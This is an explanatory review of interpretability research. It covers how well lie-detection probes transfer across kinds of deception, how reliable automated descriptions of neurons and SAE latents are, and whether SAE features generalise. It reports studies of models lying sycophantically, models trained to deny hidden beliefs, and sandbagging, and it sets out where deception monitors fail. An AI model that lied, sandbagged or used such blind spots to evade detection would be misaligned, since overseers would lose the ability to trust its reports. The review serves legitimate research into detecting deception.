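A good probe should ignore style and length, because they have nothing to do with whether a model is lying. It is less obvious that a probe for one kind of lie should detect another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

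The same probes failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The first was sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science question for the one a self-described expert prefers. In the second, the model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement defied the user's expectations and counted as the lie. Because this reverses the labels, a perfect detector of factual truth would score close to 0 on this dataset, while a perfect detector of defied expectations would score close to 1. The probes seem to track neither factual truth nor defied expectations consistently.

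Natarajan and colleagues found a similar confusion. In one of their test scenarios, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks about faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

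They tried to improve the recipe by changing the pair of instructions. Among 2,000 probes for Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Across ten deception datasets, the standard instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, chosen on validation data, raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best pair separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because they chose and scored each probe on the same data.

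Natarajan and colleagues checked how much of the gain came from this selection. The probe that did best out of 16 on half of each dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so some of the specialisation is real. They conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it. This is sensible when the kind is known in advance, but it doesn't address how to detect kinds that nobody thought of.

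### Did the test models lie?

A low score counts against a detector only if the labels are right. Many tests use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave badly. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned to repeat the sentence without believing anything about the sky. It isn't lying in either case, so a perfect lie detector would not flag it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. One model, trained to treat its user as a woman, assumed that the user was a man in 23% of new situations.

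Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms from two versions of Qwen, a family of open models. Each one reasons openly about a hidden belief, then denies the belief in its answer. One believes its user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

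The table compares three detectors on these models and on models that were only instructed to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The follow-up probe reads the activation when the model answers the question "did you lie?". The third detector uses the model's yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions instead of activations.

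| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo-style probe scored a lie higher than an honest response about three times in four (an AUROC of 0.75), but its balanced accuracy was barely better than guessing. Much of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which was set using ordinary text and didn't suit these conversations. Correcting the threshold would require labelled lies from conversations like these, and it wouldn't change the AUROC, which is far too low for confident claims about a model's beliefs.

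The two probes also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave the instructions about gender to an ordinary Qwen model, without any training, the Apollo-style probe did no better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 (chance), while the follow-up probe scored 0.85. So the Apollo-style probe can't detect this kind of lie, but the follow-up probe can until training changes the model.

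A language model that read the reasoning as well as the answers scored 0.82 on the trained models. This comparison is unfair to the probes, because Cooney and colleagues used the same reasoning to verify the models' beliefs. They acknowledge that the problem is partly circular, since proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection.

### No general direction, or too little variety?

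These failures could mean that networks have no general representation of deception, or that one exists but probes trained on narrow data learned something else. Ying and colleagues argue that both general and specific directions exist. When they trained a single linear probe on all the kinds of truth and lying they studied, it did well on every kind, including the two on which the other probes had failed.

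That result is weaker evidence for a general direction than it seems. Suppose a network represents seven kinds of lie along seven perpendicular directions. Along each direction, lies of that kind average 5 units to one side of zero and the corresponding honest statements average 5 units to the other, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A probe trained on one kind is almost always right about that kind but does no better than chance on the other six. A probe along the sum of all seven directions gets 97% right on every kind, yet it would do no better than chance on an eighth kind with its own perpendicular direction.

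Ying and colleagues also removed the direction that the joint probe had found, trained another probe, and repeated the process. The first five directions all worked across every kind. The example can't explain this, because in it any direction perpendicular to the sum must fail on at least one kind. To produce this result, a network without shared structure would need several separate directions for each kind of lie. Together with the easy transfer among the five kinds of true statement, this makes some shared structure likely. It is less clear whether the model uses that structure, since pushing activations along the general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while pushing along specific ones improved them.

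The angle between two probes is poor evidence on this question. Ying and colleagues found that it predicted transfer only moderately well (R² = 0.56), but that a different measure of similarity predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98):

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B),

where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It makes sense that a probe transfers well when its scores agree with those of a probe trained for the test. The activations varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 possible dimensions, so two probes can point in very different directions and still agree on almost every example.

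Yoo and Skapars provide more direct evidence that the same training data can yield a better probe than the one training finds. They reduced the role-playing activations to their 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. For each target dataset, they searched for the few components that gave the best transfer, but still fitted the probe's weights only on role-playing data. With 8 to 15 components, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on one insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The components the original probe relied on most did not transfer well.

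The search used labelled examples from the target dataset, so it shows that a good set of components exists but not how to find it in advance. Yoo and Skapars also asked a language model to describe each component and rate how well it would generalise, without using any target data. The 19 components with the highest ratings scored 0.881 on insider trading, which closes 78% of the gap, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, which closes 25%. The experiment covers one model and one training dataset. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) similarly reports better transfer from probes restricted to a few directions that separate different personas.

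Training on more kinds of deception has not so far helped detect kinds that are still missing from the training data, which suggests that narrow data is not the whole problem. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo-style probe on a more varied set of instructions, and its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, ran a similar test without probes. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of their lie types to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half, and combining more datasets didn't help.

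Hopkins and colleagues found that how well detectors transferred depended on the surface similarity between training and test data. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability worked on another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. These detectors could adjust the network itself and weren't limited to a single direction, so a linear probe's failure to transfer is weak evidence about whether a general direction exists. The labels may explain some of the poor transfer, since about a quarter of them changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

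Yet Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, did better than the detectors fitted to the training examples. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning on lies, though some of the transcripts were easy because they included explicit instructions to lie.

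## Do descriptions of neurons and features hold on text they were not written from?

Researchers also work in the opposite direction from probing, starting with a single neuron or SAE latent and describing what it responds to. They usually name what its most strongly activating excerpts share, using a phrase such as "days of the week" or "legal terms". Such a description is based on a handful of extreme examples, often all from one kind of text.

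### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the choice of text matters. They took 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded BERT's final-layer activation on a special token often used to summarize the sentence. This activation consists of 768 numbers, each treated as a neuron. For a given neuron, they listed the ten sentences from a source that produced the highest values.

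The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have written a confident description of the neuron that would have failed on the other two.

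Bolukbasi and colleagues then looked for patterns in many sets of ten sentences, with two annotators for each set. The annotators knew where the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random.

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

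A neuron's top-activating sentences share patterns, but the patterns depend on the source of the text. Neurons had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four sources. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is not evidence that the neuron has a special role. There were only five to eight neuron sets per source, but the gap between top and random sentences is too large to be chance.

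Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each source occupies its own region of the activation space, distinct enough for a linear classifier to tell the sources apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore differ from source to source. Second, BERT puts similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of a direction tend to resemble one another even if the direction doesn't encode what they share. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 1.6 patterns per direction and another found 0.56.

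A few odd sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. The most unusual 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most unusual 10% of sentences.

Some directions do have a consistent meaning. For 915 common tokens, the researchers checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. They found such a trend for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs in any one source, and for 1.9% in all four. If the trends in the four sources were independent, only about 0.5% of pairs would show one in all four. Still, most trends found in one source don't appear in all four.

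*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that the illusion is less likely for neurons that promote one particular next token. To guard against it further, the paper uses a varied corpus, so that each set of top prompts comes from at least two parts of the corpus. Two is still a small number, and this doesn't test the neurons at lower activations, which the paper leaves to future work.

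### Automated descriptions and their scores

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the whole process. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the method:

1. An explainer model reads excerpts on which the neuron is highly active, along with its activation on each token, and writes a short description.
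2. A simulator model sees the description and other text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Bills and colleagues also devised a causal score. They replace the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the network's output changes, relative to the change when they use the neuron's average activation instead. A score of 1 means that the output doesn't change, and 0 means that the predictions are no better than the average. This score takes a lot of computation, so they mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

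The simulator works on new text, but the score still depends on how the researcher picks that text. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts may contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a "top-and-random" score, computed on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts. Scores on this mix were higher. The task is easier because the mix contains few moderate activations, so a description can get a high correlation just by separating very active excerpts from nearly inactive ones.

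According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI also warns that even the high-scoring descriptions could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

### Do the best-scoring descriptions hold up?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit each description, then checked whether those words activated the neuron. They also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those words fit the description.

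The neurons were active on 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions (the precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the words on which the neurons were active (the recall). A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. The descriptions are still far from arbitrary, since their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons.

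A description can score above 0.8 and still be wrong this often because the excerpts used for scoring may not include the text it gets wrong. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The original score used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so the mistake can show up only if one of the random five contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the description would almost always get a perfect score despite being wrong about one of the two years.

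Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons described as representing a concept affect how the model uses that concept. For a task such as completing "The year after 2023 is", they replaced the activations of a group of neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons encode the year, the model should answer 2001. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which the output changes as predicted.

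They tried this with numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which cover 27% of the descriptions. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions did about as well as random neurons, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did much better on every task. So the layers contained neurons that mattered, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them. However, they were written to predict when a neuron is active, and a neuron could respond reliably to years without helping to calculate the next one.

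### How the choice of excerpts sets the score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat a description of an SAE latent as a classifier that should separate text on which the latent fires (has an activation above zero) from text on which it doesn't. In detection scoring, a language model uses the description to predict whether the latent fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, the model uses it to predict whether the latent fires on a set of marked tokens in the excerpt. A description that lists the right words but omits the context in which they activate the latent can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

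Each description was scored on 100 excerpts where the latent is active, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it is inactive. Descriptions written from only the top excerpts worked well for identifying text where the latent is inactive, but their accuracy fell sharply on weaker activations, which a test on top excerpts alone would have missed. Descriptions written from the whole range were more accurate on weaker activations but were sometimes too broad to be informative.

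Suppose a latent is described as "legal terms" because 95 of its top 100 excerpts contain them. It fires on 10,000 excerpts in a corpus of a million. In the top tenth of these, 95% are legal, but in the other nine tenths only 45% are. The non-legal excerpts are all about sport. Overall, half the excerpts it fires on are legal. The corpus has 20,000 legal excerpts, so the latent fires on only a quarter of them. The table shows how accurate the description is on 100 firing and 100 silent excerpts if the scorer recognises legal terms perfectly.

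| Firing excerpts | Silent excerpts: random | Silent excerpts: all legal |
|---|---|---|
| The top 100 | 97% | 48% |
| Ten from each tenth | 74% | 25% |

The latent and its description are the same in all four cases. Random excerpts where the latent doesn't fire make an easy test because only 1.5% of them are legal text. Using only legal excerpts where it doesn't fire makes the test deliberately hard, but that is the relevant test for someone who wants to use the latent to find legal text. Someone who wants to know what the model is processing whenever the latent fires needs excerpts from the whole activation range. The description could also be kept for a narrower claim, that the latent's strongest activations are on legal text.

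Scores near 74% are typical. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses Paulo and colleagues' method, reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and concludes that most of its descriptions are faithful. The "legal terms" description would get about the same detection score even though it is wrong about half the excerpts on which the latent fires. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that latents from random dictionaries can also get high scores.

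One remedy is to give a neuron several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the text that activates a neuron into groups and describes each group separately. But it starts from the text with the highest activations, so for a latent like this one it would include few of the excerpts about sport.

### Tests on contrasting text

Random text on which a latent does not fire rarely reveals that the latent's description is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every case where the latent fires, and a random excerpt will seldom contain "stop" without one of those words before it. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, therefore look for sentences on which the latent does not fire but which closely resemble those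 on which it does. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses excerpts on which the latent does not fire but another latent with a similar direction does. It also writes and tests descriptions on separate articles, samples from the whole activation range, and has two language models test each other's descriptions.

Another approach is to write new text from the description and see whether the latent fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. One latent's description was about web development instructions, but text written from it produced no activation. The latent seems to respond to the programming language Dart. Another, described as responding to third-person singular verbs, actually fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. Both cases were chosen to demonstrate a better method, so we can't infer from them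 how common such errors are.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts for each latent, based on excerpts that activate the latent rather than on its description. Of 1,347 latents in Gemma 2 2B with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of their new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate their latents as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating excerpts, so poorly matched texts did not cause the failures. No description based on what people can see in the examples would have predicted these failures.

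Most latents that scored well passed this test, though the sample was skewed towards simple ones. Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when the excerpts were shortened, which removed about 79% of those they had sampled. In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

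### Latents for reasoning

Descriptions of abstract behaviour have done much worse. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. Other researchers had interpreted such latents as representing reasoning, but reasoning text also contains many stock words, such as "wait" and "therefore".

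For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 latents with the largest difference in activation and inserted into ordinary text a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each one. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects and use the insertion method that worked best for each latent. In the 14 combinations for the three main models, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of latents.

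They then tested 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent detected and wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate it. It also tried to paraphrase reasoning that had activated the latent so that the meaning stayed the same but the latent no longer activated. After up to ten rounds per latent, none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". This is strong evidence against the simple description "reasoning". But a determined search can find a few counterexamples to almost any description, so the result doesn't show how often the description would fail on ordinary text.

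Ma and colleagues also offer a theory of why SAEs might favour stock words. They model an activation on reasoning text as a·v + b·g, where v is the direction of a stock word and g represents the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. The vector g is random, with an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over m other directions. In this model, the SAE's penalty λ on the size of its coefficients sets any coefficient smaller than λ/2 to zero. The stock word has one large coefficient, a, but those for g are typically only about b/√m. With b = 1, λ = 0.2 and m = 1,000, the SAE keeps the stock word if a is above 0.1, but keeps less than 0.2% of g's squared length.

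The model assumes, however, that all reasoning text has only the stock word in common. If the network also had a single strong direction for reasoning, the SAE would keep that too.

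## Do sparse autoencoder features carry over to new data?

A description can be wrong about a latent, but the latent is itself the result of fitting, because an SAE learns its dictionary from activations on a particular corpus. For an activation h, a standard SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where z lists the activation strengths of the latents, σ is a function that sets many of them to zero, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. In these terms, the training loss described earlier is

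L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × R(z),

averaged over the corpus, where the penalty R is usually the sum of the strengths. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the k strongest latents on each token and can do without the penalty.

This loss rewards reconstructing activations on the training corpus accurately with few latents. It doesn't measure whether the SAE will reconstruct activations on other text, whether a latent will keep its meaning there, or whether a second training run would find the same latents. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others. On synthetic data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

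### Training on another corpus

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They used 400 million tokens of web text for one and 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations for the other. Each SAE has 32,768 latents. The table gives explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

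| SAE trained on | Tested on chat | Tested on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

On each corpus, the SAE trained on the other corpus does about six points worse. The loss seems modest, but it can be much larger for the concept a researcher cares about. Kissane and colleagues studied the model's refusal direction, which is its average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to reproduce this direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. One of the web-text latents that contributed most was active on newlines, often in text about chemistry.

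The likely reason is that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so a latent for them would hardly reduce the loss. The choice of corpus mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat text captured the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. But the experiment covers one small model and one SAE per corpus, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

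### Latents as probes on 113 datasets

Researchers had a good reason to hope that probes on latents would transfer better than ordinary probes. An ordinary linear probe combines thousands of numbers and can pick up many weak shortcuts, while a probe that uses a few meaningful latents can pick up fewer. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) formalizes this idea. If the true rule and the learned rule each depend on only a few features, the learned rule will transfer to any data where those features are distributed as they were in training, even if the other features change.

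Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this hope on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from grammar to news headlines to which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they took the activation at the last token in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and passed it through a published SAE. They then scored every latent i on the training data:

sᵢ = | average of zᵢ over positive examples − average of zᵢ over negative examples |.

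They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the highest scores and trained a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) on them. They compared this classifier with five ordinary methods that use the activation directly, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and scored it once on the test data. They did this first with only the ordinary methods, then with SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores shows how much a researcher gains by adding SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the highest validation AUROC on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

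SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in harder conditions either, such as with as few as two training examples or when one class made up only 5% of the data. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Because this corrupts the validation labels too, they compared logistic regression directly with one fixed SAE probe, and the SAE probe did no better on average.

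### Why the choice must not use the test set

Choosing methods by their test scores would have made the SAEs look better than they were. Published SAEs come in many sizes and levels of sparsity, and each one gives a different probe for each number of latents. Suppose 20 SAE probes and one ordinary probe all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and the test set has 100 examples, the smallest size in the study. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 SAE probes will score about 0.96 on average, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary probe.

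Picking the best of five ordinary probes in the same way would raise their score only to about 0.935, so the group with more candidates would still seem better. In practice, SAE probes tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect. Choosing probes on validation data avoids the problem.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a slight leak of test data in their own study, since they used average test scores to choose the SAEs and the number of latents used throughout. If anything, this helped the SAEs, but they also chose the layer where the ordinary methods did best.

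A weak baseline can also make SAEs look better than they are. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use every token in the prompt, taking each latent's highest activation. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Once they could also use the whole prompt, through a learned weighting of its tokens, the SAE share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team recalls being misled several times by promising results that disappeared when they found a strong baseline.

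### The "living room" latent

For eight of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also used test data that differed in kind from the training data. Three sets had prompts translated into another language, three had the names of historical figures altered or replaced with cartoon characters, and two were deliberately extreme versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. The researchers couldn't use the original validation data to choose a method under such a shift, so they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse overall.

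One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out English prompts but only 0.64 on French ones. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. A rule with few features should transfer if those features behave the same way on new text. The probe relied on a sensible latent, but that latent behaved differently in French.

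The SAE probe also used other latents, some of which looked irrelevant, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether removing those would help. For three tasks, they had one language model describe the eight latents that differed most between classes and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for entailment. It didn't help with identifying politicians, which seems to require several latents.

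These gains are small compared with what the probes lost under the shift, so suspicious latents were not the main problem. For living rooms, there was little to recover. Individually, the eight latents scored between 0.45 and 0.65 on the French prompts. The latent ranked last, which supposedly responds to laboratory equipment, scored highest.

### When the search misses good latents

An SAE may contain a latent that works on new data even if the usual search doesn't find it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) searched 131,000 latents in Gemma 2 for ones that indicate whether a question is answerable. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. The best latents were about 80% accurate on other SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe.

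Results on other kinds of question were erratic. In a late layer, several of these latents and the linear probe did well on equations that might contain an undefined variable. A few latents did well on questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people, where the linear probe did badly. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions about a passage. In an earlier layer, the latents chosen on SQuAD mostly did worse. That layer contained other latents that did well on the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the age questions, but the search on SQuAD hadn't picked them. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but elsewhere it did no better than the best single latent.

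Heindrich and colleagues conclude that researchers need better ways to search. But finding a good latent for each dataset doesn't show that the SAE has a latent for answerability. A latent that responds to famous names would sort the celebrity questions correctly, and one that responds to undefined variables would sort the equations, but neither would help with the other task.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a clearer failure on the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get past a model's refusals. The shifted test data came from different sources and used new jailbreaks. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

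A linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 even on the shifted data. No single latent could fit the training data, but a probe with about 20 latents could. That probe also did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse on the shifted ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team had expected SAE probes to have the advantage under distribution shift. They later noted that an SAE may have latents for spurious correlations as well as for the true signal. If so, using only a few latents does not favour the signal.

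Some of the signal may also be missing from the SAE. Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations was only 0.002 worse than one trained on the original activations when tested on held-out prompts, but 0.048 worse on the shifted data. A reconstruction that seems almost perfect on familiar prompts can therefore lose information that matters on new ones. After these results, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

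### Different random seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. Latents have no natural order, so they paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones). They did this once with the encoder vectors, which determine when a latent fires, and once with the decoder vectors, which are the latents' directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner and a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

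By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Agreement was higher for older SAE designs that use a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, and lower for larger dictionaries.

Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but some unshared ones also seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A description can therefore pass a test on new text even when a second training run doesn't produce the same latent.

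Two runs can also learn the same subspace without learning the same latents. Suppose the activations for some family of patterns fill a plane. Any two directions that span the plane can describe it, so two SAEs may learn different pairs and have no latent in common. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this in 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2. On average, a latent's direction had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, though this test is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder. Some latents almost never recurred in other runs, but the subspaces they spanned did recur.

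These unstable latents also mattered less to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many of them as stable latents, to compensate for their firing less often, and this still did much less damage. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. The researchers also built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often, and after brief further training these SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. Differences between seeds therefore undermine claims about a particular latent more than claims about an SAE as a whole.

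An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately even when training hasn't settled on particular latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With one design on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of latents matched by Paulo and Belrose's standard. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Results for different seeds suggest that even two full-sized runs might not agree much better. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually find the same latents, but the proof assumes there is only one best set of latents. If many pairs of directions describe a plane equally well, that assumption fails and more data won't help.

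### New combinations of known concepts

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, consider new data in which every concept is familiar but some appear together for the first time. They argue that linear probes and SAEs both fail on such data because networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

For example, suppose three concepts share a two-dimensional activation, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Each concept has a strength between 0 and 1, and the activation is the sum of the three directions, each multiplied by its concept's strength. In the training data, concept 2 appears with either concept 1 or concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never appear together. A probe must detect whether the strength of concept 1 is above 0.5.

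A probe that reads the first coordinate works perfectly on the training data. That coordinate equals the strength of concept 1 when concepts 1 and 2 are present, and it is never above zero when concepts 2 and 3 are present. But if concepts 1 and 3 appear together with strengths 0.8 and 0.6, the activation is (0.2, −0.6), and the probe wrongly classifies concept 1 as weak. If all strengths are equally likely, the probe will miss three quarters of the cases with this pair where concept 1 is above 0.5. An SAE latent that copies the first coordinate when it is positive would give the exact strength of concept 1 on all the training data, but would understate it when concepts 1 and 3 appear together.

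Sparse coding, an older method, also uses a dictionary of directions but has no trained encoder. Instead, it runs a new search on each activation for a few strengths that rebuild it. With at most two of the concepts and no negative strengths, the only way to make (0.2, −0.6) is 0.8 of concept 1 plus 0.6 of concept 3. Sparse coding therefore gets this case right even though the combination is new.

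But sparse coding needs the right directions. In synthetic tests with up to 10,000 concepts, it was about 97% accurate on new combinations of concepts when Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the true dictionary of directions. When it had to learn the dictionary, it beat a linear probe by 92% to 83% with up to 500 concepts but fell behind with many more. Sparse coding with an SAE's dictionary barely helped, because the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

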